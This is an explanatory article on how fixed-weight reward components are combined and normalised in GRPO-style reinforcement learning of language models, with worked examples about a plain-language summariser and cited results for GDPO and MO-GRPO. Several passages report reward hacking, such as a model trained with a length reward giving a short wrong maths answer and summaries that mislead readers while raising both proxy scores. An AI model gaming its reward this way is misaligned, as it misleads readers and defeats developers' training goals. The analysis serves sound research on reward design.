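# Combining several reward signals with fixed weights when training language models by reinforcement learning

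## How several scores become one training signal

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own responses. The model writes several responses to a request, a scoring procedure gives each one a number, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. This usually happens late in training, after the model has learned to continue text and follow instructions.

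Developers usually want a response to have more than one quality, such as being both correct and short, or both helpful and polite. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, which is to score each quality separately, add the scores and train the model on the total. Each score is a *component* of the reward. Many developers multiply each component by a fixed number, its *weight*, before adding, to express how much it should count.

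### Policy, response and reward

The model being trained is called the *policy*. Given a *prompt* (the request and any accompanying text) and the response so far, the policy assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Sampling* a response means drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can yield different responses. Training depends on this variety because it reinforces the better responses over the worse ones.

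The *reward* is the number that a finished response receives. Sometimes a program can compute it from a rule. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI's report on its reasoning model, describes checking the final answers to mathematics problems automatically and running code against test cases. Where no rule will do, developers train a *reward model*, a second network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a score. The *RLHF Book*, Nathan Lambert's online textbook on learning from human feedback, describes the standard method, which is to collect people's preferences between responses and fine-tune a language model on them until it can score any new text. The preferences can also come from a model. For its helpfulness score, DeepSeek-AI had another of its own models judge each pair of responses four times, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner.

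### From rewards to an update

A common way to turn rewards into changes in the policy is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced. GRPO simplifies an older method, proximal policy optimisation, which trains an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO saves memory by dropping that network and instead comparing each response's reward with the average reward of other responses to the same prompt.

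One step begins with a *group*, the set of responses that the policy samples for a single prompt. Shao and colleagues used 64 responses per group and DeepSeek-AI used 16; the default is 8 in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of an open-source training library. Each response *i* then receives its reward Rᵢ, and the algorithm computes its *advantage*:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Here mean(R) is the average reward in the group and std(R) is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. A response's advantage is positive if its reward is above the group's average and negative if it is below. For example, a reward of 0.8 gives a positive advantage in a group that averages 0.6 but a negative one in a group that averages 0.9. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt's rewards contribute nothing to the update.

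Finally the optimiser changes the policy's parameters so as to increase the group average of this product:

(new probability of response *i* / old probability of response *i*) × Aᵢ

The product increases when a response with a positive Aᵢ becomes more probable or one with a negative Aᵢ becomes less probable. The size of the advantage determines how strongly the update favors that change, and a clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain from changing the ratio. Many versions also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference copy, though Hugging Face leaves it out by default. The policy then samples new responses and the process repeats. DeepSeek-AI ran 10,400 such steps for the first version of its model, each with 32 prompts and 512 responses in total.

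Every token in a response receives the same advantage. Suppose a summary explains a term well but gets a dosage wrong. If its total reward is above average, the update makes both the explanation and the error more probable, and only comparison across many other responses can separate them. Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, object to this when different reward components apply to different parts of a text. In their example, a model solves a mathematics problem and then states its confidence. A badly judged confidence figure lowers the advantage of the solution's tokens too, even when the solution is right.

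### Putting the weighted sum into the formula

With *n* components the reward for a response is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is a component and each w its weight. GRPO needs a single number per response, and this sum supplies it. The order of operations here is *sum-then-normalise*: add the weighted components first, then subtract the group mean and divide by the standard deviation. Hugging Face makes this the default and gives every component a weight of 1.0 unless the user sets something else. The library also offers the reverse order, which normalises each component separately before adding.

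Since the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, the advantage of response *i* can be written out component by component:

Aᵢ = [w₁(r₁ᵢ − mean(r₁)) + … + wₙ(rₙᵢ − mean(rₙ))] / std(R)

Each component contributes its distance from its own group average, multiplied by its weight, and all the components are divided by the same standard deviation. Adding a constant to a component has no effect because subtracting the average removes it. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive constant also has no effect, because it scales the numerator and the standard deviation equally. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 therefore give the same training run as 1 and 1, or 50 and 50. Only the ratios between weights matter, so a developer with two components has one number to choose.

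Liu and colleagues show the cancellation with a group of two responses. Total rewards of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.7071 and +0.7071, and so do totals of 0 and 2. (These figures use G − 1 in the standard deviation, where G is the group size; dividing by G gives −1 and +1.) Liu and colleagues consider this a defect because they think a response that satisfies two components should be reinforced more strongly than one that satisfies a single component. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that in a group of two, the advantages preserve only which response scored higher. In larger groups, they also preserve how far apart the responses are relative to the group's overall spread.

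The cancellation depends on dividing by the standard deviation. Some variants of GRPO only subtract the mean, so doubling every weight doubles every advantage. Hugging Face notes that the size of each update in these variants depends directly on the raw scale of the reward.

### Why developers use several components

Li, Woo and colleagues write in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) that "no single signal captures everything one wants." The simplest case combines rewards for correctness and format. DeepSeek-AI gave its model an accuracy reward for the right answer and a format reward for placing the reasoning between designated tags, and weighted the two equally. The format reward is useful because a correct answer is hard to grade if a program can't locate it. The trained model mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, so for the next version DeepSeek-AI added a third reward, the proportion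 of words in the target language. Performance dropped slightly, but the company kept the reward because people found the output more readable.

Combined rewards also often include a length score. *CONCUR* (2026) studies training on mathematics, code, instruction-following and writing together. Every task has a length component that gives full reward up to a reference length and falls to zero at twice that length. The writing task adds a reward model's score. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) uses a weighted sum of a topic-matching score and a length score directly in the GRPO formula.

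In *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one reward model to give four scores between 0 and 1, for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, and added them with a weight of 1 each. They chose this over a single overall score, which they say entangles the criteria, because separate scores stay interpretable and let the developer adjust the weights. They planned to raise the weight on safety if the finished model failed on a set of sensitive prompts, but it didn't fail. They also warn that badly chosen weights could lead the model to sacrifice one quality for another in a way nobody wanted.

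### An example: plain-language summaries

A plain-language summary explains a piece of research, often medical, to readers without training in the field. Suppose a developer wants a model to write such summaries and trains it with GRPO on two components. One is a *readability score*, a number from a formula or a model that is meant to say how easy a text is to read. The other is a *rater-style preference score*, a reward model's prediction of how a human rater would judge the summary. Both run from 0 to 1, higher is better, and the weights are equal:

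R = 0.5 × readability + 0.5 × preference

Take a group of four summaries of the same paper, with invented scores:

| Summary | Readability | Preference | Reward R | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | +1.41 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.50 | −1.41 |

The group mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation (dividing by G) is about 0.071. The update makes summary A more probable and summary D less probable, and does not push B or C in either direction. Readability varies more than preference within this group, so it has more influence on the update despite the equal weights. As a result, the update favors A over C, even though A has the worst preference score of the four and C has the best.

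The developer wants readers to understand the research correctly. That is the *target*, and it is not among the scores in the table. Readability and preference are *proxies*, measurable scores that the developer uses in place of the target. The readability score concerns only one condition for understanding, ease of reading, so a text that is easy to read but wrong can score high. The preference score predicts a reader's rating, which records what the reader thought of the text rather than what they understood from it. The weighted sum of the two scores is also a proxy.

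Researchers can measure the target by giving people a summary and then asking them questions about its content. But *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) needed 50 participants, for an average of 88 minutes each, to collect results on 300 readings. With 512 responses at each of 10,400 steps, DeepSeek-AI's run produced about 5.3 million responses. Even a far smaller run would need scores faster than any panel of readers could supply them, so developers use proxies instead.

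Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, measured formula-based readability, readers' ratings and comprehension on the same texts. They took 50 medical abstracts with human-written summaries, had a language model write six more versions of each summary, and recruited 150 lay readers online. Three standard readability formulas rated the model's summaries as easier than the human ones, while the readers' ratings showed almost no significant differences. But readers of the human summaries did significantly better on multiple-choice questions about the content. A developer who saw only the formula scores and the ratings would have judged the model's summaries to be at least as good.

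The gap is not inevitable. Chan and colleagues let readers ask a chatbot questions, and the chatbot then wrote each reader a personal summary. Both comprehension and ratings were higher than for expert-written summaries. However, those readers had discussed the abstract with the chatbot before the test, which may explain some of the difference.

Training on proxies risks *reward hacking*, which means raising the training reward in a way that lowers the target. Li, Woo and colleagues give an example with a small model and two reward components, one for a correct answer and one for a response under 200 tokens. The model was asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. After training on correctness alone, it worked through the problem in 205 tokens and reached the right answer, 4. After training on the sum of the two components, it gave only a wrong answer, "1", in 8 tokens.

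A summariser could go wrong less visibly. Suppose a trial found that a drug lowered blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, and only at the higher dose. The summary "The drug lowers blood pressure" is shorter and easier to read, and a rater who hasn't read the trial may well prefer it. Both reward components then go up and the advantage is positive, even though the summary leads readers to believe something the trial did not find.

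## Why equal weights do not give equal influence

In the group of four summaries, readability affected the totals more than preference did, despite the equal weights, because its scores varied more. A component on which the responses hardly differ adds nearly the same amount to each total, so it does little to separate them. If the summaries that score well on readability also tend to score badly on preference, the readability score can cancel the effect of the preference score or even reverse it.

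Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derived a formula that covers both effects.

### A formula for influence

The *influence* of a component is the correlation between its score and the advantage across the responses in a group. When influence is near 1, the update makes responses that score high on the component more probable. When it is near 0, the component's score is almost unrelated to which responses become more probable. When it is negative, the update tends to make responses that score high on the component less probable.

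A simplified update shows why correlation is a sensible measure. Suppose one update multiplies the probability of each response in the group by 1 + ηA, where A is the response's advantage and η is a small step size. The average score on a component then changes by

η × influence × standard deviation of the component

so the sign of the influence decides whether the component goes up or down. Real updates follow this only roughly, because all responses share the same network parameters, and making one response more probable changes the probability of others.

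Now write s₁ for the first component after multiplying it by its weight, s₂ for the second, and so on, with R as their total. Under sum-then-normalise,

influence of s₁ = [Var(s₁) + Cov(s₁, s₂) + … + Cov(s₁, sₙ)] / [std(R) × std(s₁)]

The advantage is R minus a constant, divided by a positive constant. Neither operation changes a correlation, so s₁ has the same correlation with the advantage as with R. By definition, that correlation is the covariance of s₁ and R divided by the product of their standard deviations. Because R is a sum, its covariance with s₁ is the sum of the covariances of s₁ with each component. One of those components is s₁ itself, and the covariance of s₁ with itself is its variance.

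The variance in the numerator is the component's own contribution, and it is larger when the responses in the group differ more on that component. The covariances with the other components add to this when they are positive, meaning the two components tend to rise and fall together, and subtract from it when they are negative, meaning one tends to be high where the other is low. The denominator only rescales the result to lie between −1 and 1.

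Ichihara and colleagues state the result for unweighted components and an infinitely large group. It extends to components with positive weights, because multiplying a component by a positive number does not change its correlations. The formula also holds exactly for a group of any size when it uses that group's own variances and covariances. These can be computed by dividing by either the group size G (population) or G − 1 (sample), because the divisor cancels.

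When the components are uncorrelated, the covariances are zero and the formula reduces to std(s₁) / std(R), so each component's influence is proportional to its weight times its standard deviation. Ichihara and colleagues illustrate this with two random rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. With equal weights, the formula gives them influences of 0.20 and 0.98.

The formula depends on a component's units, through the standard deviation, but not on the component's importance or average level. If the developer of the summariser switched to a readability formula that runs from 0 to 100 and left the weights at one half each, the spread of the readability scores would be a hundred times what it was, and preference would have almost no influence.

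### Influence in the summary example

Suppose the readability and preference scores are uncorrelated and each has a weight of 0.5, but in a typical group the readability scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the preference scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. Such a gap is plausible because a summariser can vary its sentence length and vocabulary a great deal, while a reward model gives most competent summaries similar scores.

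After weighting, the standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.025. The variance of the total is 0.10² + 0.025² = 0.010625, so its standard deviation is about 0.103. The influences are

readability: 0.10 / 0.103 ≈ 0.97
preference: 0.025 / 0.103 ≈ 0.24

The squares of these two numbers add up to 1 and give each component's share of the variance in the advantage, which is about 94% for readability and 6% for preference. A developer who set equal weights has therefore trained almost entirely on readability.

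Now let the two scores have a correlation of −0.3. This could happen if the reward model likes full explanations and the readability score rewards short sentences. The covariance of the weighted scores is −0.3 × 0.10 × 0.025 = −0.00075. It enters the total's variance twice, which brings the standard deviation down to about 0.0955, and the influences become

readability: (0.01 − 0.00075) / (0.0955 × 0.10) ≈ 0.97
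preference: (0.000625 − 0.00075) / (0.0955 × 0.025) ≈ −0.05

Preference now has slightly negative influence, even though it has half the weight. Training lowers the preference score because favoring more readable summaries reduces it by more than the preference component raises it. With two components, this reversal happens whenever their correlation is below the negative of the ratio of the smaller weighted standard deviation to the larger, here −0.025/0.10 = −0.25. A mild conflict between the scores is therefore enough when one varies four times as much as the other.

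The imbalance is greater in the group of four summaries. Readability has a standard deviation of about 0.19 and preference about 0.07, and the correlation between them is −0.76. This gives readability an influence of 0.94 and preference an influence of −0.50.

### Correcting the weights by hand

Two uncorrelated components have equal influence when their weighted standard deviations are equal, so each weight should be inversely proportional to the component's standard deviation. For standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.05, the weights are 0.2 and 0.8. Each weighted standard deviation is then 0.04, and the total's standard deviation is about 0.057. Each influence is about 0.71 (1/√2) rather than one half, because the squares of the influences add up to 1. The same weights also give equal influence when the components are correlated, but the level changes. At a correlation of −0.3, both influences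 are 0.59.

These weights suit only one set of standard deviations, and the standard deviations change during training. Suppose the model learns to write uniformly readable summaries, and the standard deviation of readability falls from 0.20 to 0.02 while that of preference stays at 0.05. With the original equal weights, the influence of readability is now 0.37 and that of preference is 0.93. With the corrected weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the influence of readability is only 0.10. Standard deviations also differ from prompt to prompt. Some papers are hard to explain simply, so their summaries vary widely in readability, while the summaries of other papers are all about equally clear.

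A developer can partly monitor each reward component's influence with the GRPO trainer from Hugging Face, which logs the mean and standard deviation of each component during training. Its documented metrics don't include the correlations between components, which the developer would need in order to notice that a component's influence had turned negative. The relevant standard deviation is the one within groups, because one computed over a whole batch includes the differences between prompts, which GRPO removes when it subtracts each group's mean.

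### Normalising each component first

The alternative is *normalise-then-sum*. For each component separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation. This gives every response one advantage per component. Then multiply these by the weights and add them up:

Aᵢ = w₁ × (r₁ᵢ − mean(r₁)) / std(r₁) + … + wₙ × (rₙᵢ − mean(rₙ)) / std(rₙ)

Ichihara and colleagues call this method MO-GRPO, for multi-objective GRPO, although their version adds the terms without weights. Within any one group, the method is equivalent to replacing each weight w with w/std(r). This is the same correction as in the hand calculation, but the standard deviation is recomputed for every group, so it is never out of date.

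Applied to the four summaries, with weights of 0.5 and population standard deviations throughout, the change of order produces a different winner:

| Summary | Readability | Preference | Advantage, sum-then-normalise | Advantage, normalise-then-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | +1.41 | +0.09 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | +0.44 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.6 | −1.41 | −0.53 |

Summary C, which has the best preference score, now gains most. Summary A still gains a little because its excellent readability just outweighs its poor preference score. Both components have an influence of about 0.35. This is low because the two scores are strongly negatively correlated in this group, so no advantage can correlate highly with both.

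Ichihara and colleagues give a smaller example with three responses and two rewards, the first scoring 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and the second 0.15, 0.13 and 0.05. Their printed GRPO advantages of −1.38, 0.43 and 0.95 do not match their own formula. With their stated mean of 0.61 and population standard deviation of 0.29, the correct values are −1.26, 0.07 and 1.19. Their MO-GRPO figures are correct and sum to −0.30, 0.46 and −0.16 across the two rewards. The correction slightly strengthens their conclusion that GRPO most favors the third response, which is the best on the first reward and by far the worst on the second, while MO-GRPO favors the middle one, which is average on the first reward and nearly the best on the second.

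Normalising first also makes the units irrelevant. Ichihara and colleagues prove that multiplying any component by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, then leaves the ranking of the responses unchanged. Under sum-then-normalise, rescaling one component can change the ranking. Normalising first is therefore useful when one component is a reward model, whose output often has no natural scale.

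Normalising removes the effect of unequal spread, but with three or more components, correlations between them can still make their influences unequal. Ichihara and colleagues show that, after normalising, K equally weighted, uncorrelated components each have an influence of exactly 1/√K. When components are correlated, the influence of each depends on how well it agrees with the rest. Suppose the developer of the summariser adds a brevity score that has a correlation of 0.6 with readability and none with preference. After normalising, readability and brevity each have an influence of 0.78 and preference has 0.49, because two of the three components reward much the same thing. If preference instead had a correlation of −0.6 with both, its influence would be −0.15 and the other two would each have 0.75.

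### GDPO and the case of two responses

Liu and colleagues made the same change of order in their method, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), but for a different reason. They objected that GRPO gives the same advantages to groups that ought to differ.

Their basic example has two responses to a prompt and two yes-or-no rewards, so each response's total is 0, 1 or 2. Ignoring order, there are six possible pairs of totals. As seen earlier, GRPO gives (0, 1) and (0, 2) the same advantages, which are −0.71 and +0.71 with the sample standard deviation used throughout this example. The pair (1, 2) also gets these advantages. The tied pairs (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) all get 0 and 0, so the six pairs produce only two distinct sets of advantages.

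GDPO normalises each reward separately. In the pair (0, 2), the better response scores higher on both rewards and gets +0.71 for each, or +1.41 in total. In (0, 1), it scores higher on one reward and gets +0.71, because the tie on the other contributes nothing. In (1, 2), both responses satisfy one reward and only the better one satisfies the other, which again gives +0.71. There are now three distinct outcomes, and a response that is better on both rewards gets twice the advantage of a response that is better on one.

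The number of distinct outcomes grows with the number of responses, and it grows faster for GDPO than for GRPO. But some groups with tied totals remain uninformative under GDPO. Suppose three responses get 1, 1, 0 on the first reward and 0, 0, 1 on the second. The second reward is the exact opposite of the first, so the two sets of normalised advantages cancel and all three responses get zero, just as under GRPO. Liu and colleagues use this example and incorrectly say that GDPO would give the responses non-zero advantages.

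GDPO can distinguish successes by how rare they are. Suppose that, of four responses, only the first satisfies reward one, only the second and third satisfy reward two, and the fourth satisfies neither. The totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0. GRPO gives the first three responses the same advantage, 0.5. GDPO gives 0.63 to the first response, whose success is rarer, and 0.37 to each of the second and third. A yes-or-no reward has its largest standard deviation when half the group succeeds, so dividing by the standard deviation magnifies rare successes and rare failures equally.

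After summing the normalised components, GDPO normalises the result again across the *batch*, which is all the responses to all the prompts in one training step. The sum of K uncorrelated normalised components has a standard deviation of √K, so without this second normalisation, adding components would make the updates larger. Liu and colleagues report that training occasionally failed to converge when they left it out. It divides every group by the same number, so it does not change the ranking of responses within a group or the influence of any component there. Groups in which the components agree also keep larger advantages than groups in which they conflict, a difference that GRPO removes.

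That difference affects how much noise is amplified. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, point out that negative covariance between components can shrink the standard deviation of the total towards zero. GRPO then divides by this small number, which turns whatever small differences remain into full-sized advantages. For example, if two equally spread components have a correlation of −0.95 within a group, their total varies only about a third as much as either component does. GRPO scales that remaining variation back up as if it were a clear result, whereas normalise-then-sum leaves it small.

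### What happened in training

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model answers a request by calling outside programs. They trained the 1.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, sampling four responses per question. A format reward was 1 if the output had the required structure and 0 otherwise. A correctness reward, from −3 to 3, measured how well the tool names, parameter names and values matched the reference. The figures below are averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a public test of tool calling.

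| Model and training | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B, before training | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO scored higher than GRPO on both measures at both model sizes. It led by 2.6 and 4.3 percentage points for the smaller model and by 1.7 and 0.6 for the larger, which are modest margins compared with the effect of training itself. Liu and colleagues do not report the spread between runs for these test figures, so the 0.6-point gain in format for the larger model could easily be chance. Their training curves show GDPO reaching higher levels of both rewards, although the number of steps it took to learn the format varied more between runs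 than with GRPO.

In the tool-calling runs, the model trained without the division never learned the format (the row with 0%), although it reached a correctness reward similar to GDPO's. This happened even though skipping the division separates the pairs (0, 1) and (0, 2), which get advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to instability.

The influence formula suggests a more specific reason, which is that dropping the division changes the balance between groups. Within each group, it multiplies all the advantages by the same number, so the correlations stay the same and the component with the wider range still dominates. For example, one group's responses might differ only in format, with half passing and half failing, while another's differ only in correctness, with half scoring 3 and half −3. With division by the population standard deviation, both groups give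 advantages of ±1. Without it, the format group gives ±0.5 and the correctness group ±3. Under ordinary GRPO, the model can therefore learn the format at full strength from a question on which all four responses are equally wrong, but without the division most of that training signal is lost. This explanation fits the result, though nobody has tested it on these runs.

Liu and colleagues also trained a larger model on programming problems, with separate rewards for passing tests, running without errors, and staying within a length limit while passing every test. On each of four test sets, the models trained with GRPO and GDPO had pass rates within a percentage point of each other, but the GDPO model wrote fewer programs with errors and fewer overlong responses.

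The largest effect comes from image captioning, where the rewards are continuous numbers rather than yes-or-no checks. In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on three equally weighted rewards: the share of a caption's statements that are correct and refer to something visible, the share of a reference caption's content that it covers, and the quality of its language. They changed only whether the rewards were normalised before or after being summed. On a measure of correctness and completeness, the untrained model scored 43.3, normalise-then-sum raised the score to 52.0, and sum-then-normalise, the default, lowered it to 38.0. The three models ranked in the same order on two other caption tests. Training with sum-then-normalise also produced captions less than half as long as the others, averaging 96 against 203. This is a single comparison on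 one model, but a difference of 14 points is hard to dismiss.

Chen and colleagues found a smaller benefit from GDPO. Their model converts an image into a short list of objects and relations, then answers questions from that list. The rewards cover the answer, the format, and the list's sufficiency and brevity. Training with GDPO instead of GRPO improved accuracy by 2% on average.

Ichihara and colleagues also tested MO-GRPO outside language, on a simulated two-jointed robot arm that has to stay close to four targets at once, with one reward for each. The best possible total is about 1.76 per step. Over five runs, GRPO averaged 1.29 and MO-GRPO 1.48, though their ranges overlapped. The researchers then set the standard deviation of the first reward to 2, so that it would dominate. GRPO fell to 1.14 and MO-GRPO only to 1.40. The gain was in the other three rewards, as the formula suggests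 it should be. On the first, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.37 and 0.36. The researchers saw the same imbalance in translation, where a high-variance readability score outweighed accuracy under GRPO.

### What normalising costs

Dividing by the standard deviation gives every component the same spread, including a component that hardly varies. If the differences in preference between the four summaries were a hundredth of their size, giving scores of 0.599, 0.600, 0.601 and 0.600, the normalised values would be exactly the same as before. Summary C would still score higher overall than summary A, although C's lead in preference would be only 0.002 and A's lead in readability would be 0.4. No reward model is precise to the third decimal place, so half of this update would be based on noise.

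The code that Liu and colleagues published adds 0.0001 to each standard deviation before dividing, and Chen and colleagues use a similar constant for components that are nearly the same across a group. When a component has exactly the same value across a group, the added constant prevents division by zero and the component contributes nothing. In the case above, it reduces the preference term by only about a tenth, and C stays ahead. The constant doesn't halve a component's effect until the component's standard deviation falls to 0.0001. A larger constant would suppress more noise, but a component's influence would again depend on the scale of its score, because what counts as a small standard deviation depends on that scale.

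Whether the magnification helps depends on why a component varies so little. Ichihara and colleagues ran a test in which a model chooses among 50 actions of unknown quality and sees three noisy measurements of each choice. The noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and MO-GRPO found good actions faster than GRPO. But the three measurements rank the actions identically on average, and the one with the smallest variance was the most accurate, so magnifying it was bound to help. By contrast, if a preference model gives every summary about the same mark and the remaining variation is mostly error, magnifying its score would mostly amplify error.

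Normalising within each group also discards information about how widely that group's rewards varied. Suppose the summaries of one paper range from impenetrable to clear, while those of another are all clear with slight variations. Dividing each group's readability scores by their standard deviation makes readability count the same in both groups. GRPO already does this to the total reward. Normalise-then-sum does it to every component separately, and GDPO's later batch-wide step cannot recover the original sizes of the differences.

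A deeper objection is that a weight can represent either an exchange rate or a share of influence. As an exchange rate, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 mean that the developer accepts a loss of 0.05 in the preference score in return for a gain of 0.05 in readability. Sum-then-normalise keeps that rate in every group. Normalise-then-sum instead gives each component its share of influence, at least when the components are uncorrelated, but the exchange rate then depends on the group. If the standard deviations are 0.20 for readability and 0.05 for preference, a gain of 0.20 in readability offsets a loss of 0.05 in preference, and the figure will be different for the next prompt. If both scores were in meaningful units, such as the probability that a reader understands the main finding and the probability that a reader understands the risks, a fixed exchange rate would be the sensible choice and unequal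 influence would not be a defect. For a readability formula and a reward model, whose units are largely unrelated, no exchange rate is worth defending, and equalising the influence is at least a clear rule.

Normalising rewards to give them equal influence is still a choice of values. In the tool-calling task, correctness ran from −3 to 3 and format from 0 to 1, and a developer might choose such ranges on purpose so that correctness counts for more. Normalising removes that emphasis unless the developer restores it through the weights. Equal influence also does not guarantee a useful result. Ichihara and colleagues trained two models to follow instructions, using a reward model that tends to prefer long answers and a second reward for staying close to a reference length. For the Qwen model, GRPO raised the reward model's score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36.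 MO-GRPO finished at 5.51 and 0.44, almost where the model had started. The researchers regard this as the best outcome when two important rewards conflict, but a developer who cared mainly about the quality of the answers could fairly say that the training achieved nothing.

Developers who normalise first therefore still have to choose weights. *DECOMPOSER* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) used GDPO to train a model that turns a list of musical notes into a short program that plays them. One reward measured how faithfully the program reproduced the notes, and the other measured how readable its code was. With no weight on readability, the model tended to write long programs that spelled out the music note by note. Increasing that weight made the code more readable but the music less accurate. Kim and colleagues tried several values and settled on 1.0 for faithfulness and 0.5 for readability,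 which would give influences of about 0.89 and 0.45 if the two rewards were uncorrelated. Normalising makes the ratio of the weights easier to interpret, but the ratio doesn't always control the result. Liu and colleagues found that moderate changes in a weight had little effect when one reward was much easier to satisfy than the other.

### Which order the libraries use

The developer of the summariser would get sum-then-normalise by default in Hugging Face's trainer. The trainer can also divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's, or not divide at all. Neither option changes the relative influence of the components within a group, because both apply after the components have been summed.

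To change the influence, a developer has to set the option for combining several rewards to "normalize_then_sum". According to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a guide to reproducing published methods with the library, this setting turns on GDPO, including the batch-wide step. When version 1.10 was the latest stable release, the guide still described it as a setting to enable. In verl, the training library that Liu and colleagues used for their experiments, users select the advantage calculation by name and can register their own. Liu and colleagues have published versions of GDPO for both libraries and for NVIDIA's NeMo RL.

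## Why the easier component tends to win

Normalising can give two components the same spread, but it can't make them equally easy to earn. For example, a reward for a correct answer and a reward for a short answer may each be worth 0 or 1, but a model can make almost any answer short, while it can make an answer correct only if it can solve the problem. On hard prompts, this difference can determine the update regardless of the weights.

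### A weight that cancels

Suppose a model answers a hard mathematics problem eight times and gets it wrong every time. The reward is 1 for a correct answer plus w for a short one, and two of the eight answers are short. The rewards are then w, w and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25w and a population standard deviation of about 0.433w. Under sum-then-normalise the advantages are

short answers: (w − 0.25w) / 0.433w ≈ +1.73
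long answers: (0 − 0.25w) / 0.433w ≈ −0.58

Every term contains w, so w cancels. A developer who sets w to 0.01 because shortness hardly matters gets the same update from this group as one who sets it to 1, and short wrong answers become more probable. Changing w affects the update only when w is so close to zero that the weighted standard deviation is comparable to the small constant many implementations add to it before dividing.

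According to *Multi-Reward Hacking*, by Li and colleagues, when K of the n responses in a group earn the same reward and the rest earn nothing, those K responses each get an advantage of √((n − K)/K) and the others each get −√(K/(n − K)). A single short answer among eight gets +2.65, so the push towards short answers is strongest while they are still rare.

One correct answer in the group is enough to make the weights matter again. In the table below, one of the long answers is correct in the second and third rows:

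| Group of eight, two short | Weights (correct, short) | Correct and long | Wrong and short | Wrong and long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None correct | any | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| One correct | 0.5, 0.5 | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One correct | 0.9, 0.1 | +2.62 | −0.13 | −0.47 |

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the update favors the correct answer and slightly discourages the short wrong ones, as the developer intended. But hard prompts seldom produce such a group. If each answer has a 5% chance of being correct, about 66% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, compared with 0.4% when the chance is 50%.

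*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the same cancellation for groups in which all the responses agree on an answer, and notes that the shared answer may be wrong. If it is right, the update favors the short responses. The direction of that update is harmless, but the weight still doesn't affect its size.

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, observed the cancellation while training a language model on ALFWorld, a simulated household where the model acts through text commands. The model earned 10 points for completing a task, 0 for failing, and a small reward for predicting what it would observe next. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the prediction reward. The advantages reached a similar size in all three runs, between about 7 and 9. The trained models predicted their observations almost perfectly, but their success rates were 1% or less.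 When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of a model trained without the prediction reward.

The evidence for length penalties is weaker. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with a length term on wrong answers. Even at a weight of 0.01, accuracy on a standard test fell from 88.8% to 65.8%, and responses shrank from about 5,550 tokens to 900. But one of their two runs without that term also collapsed. The reward formula they print also penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, the opposite of what their explanation requires. These runs are consistent with the cancellation but don't establish that it caused the collapse.

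The weight cancels because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so other ways of scaling can preserve it. If the algorithm only subtracts the mean, the short answers get 0.75w and the long ones −0.25w. Under normalise-then-sum, correctness contributes nothing to an all-wrong group, while shortness contributes +1.73w for short answers and −0.58w for long ones, so a small w keeps the effect small compared with that of groups in which correctness varies. *APR* (2026) recommends DAPO, a variant of GRPO that updates only on groups containing both right and wrong answers. The filter has to check correctness, because a filter on total reward would keep any all-wrong group in which the lengths differed. Wang found that skipping the all-failed groups recovered only part of the lost performance.

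Full-strength updates from groups in which every response is wrong are sometimes useful. They may have helped with learning the format in the tool-calling runs, since a well-formed wrong tool call is progress towards a correct one. Making a wrong answer shorter usually doesn't bring the model closer to a correct answer.

### Why equal treatment favors the easier reward

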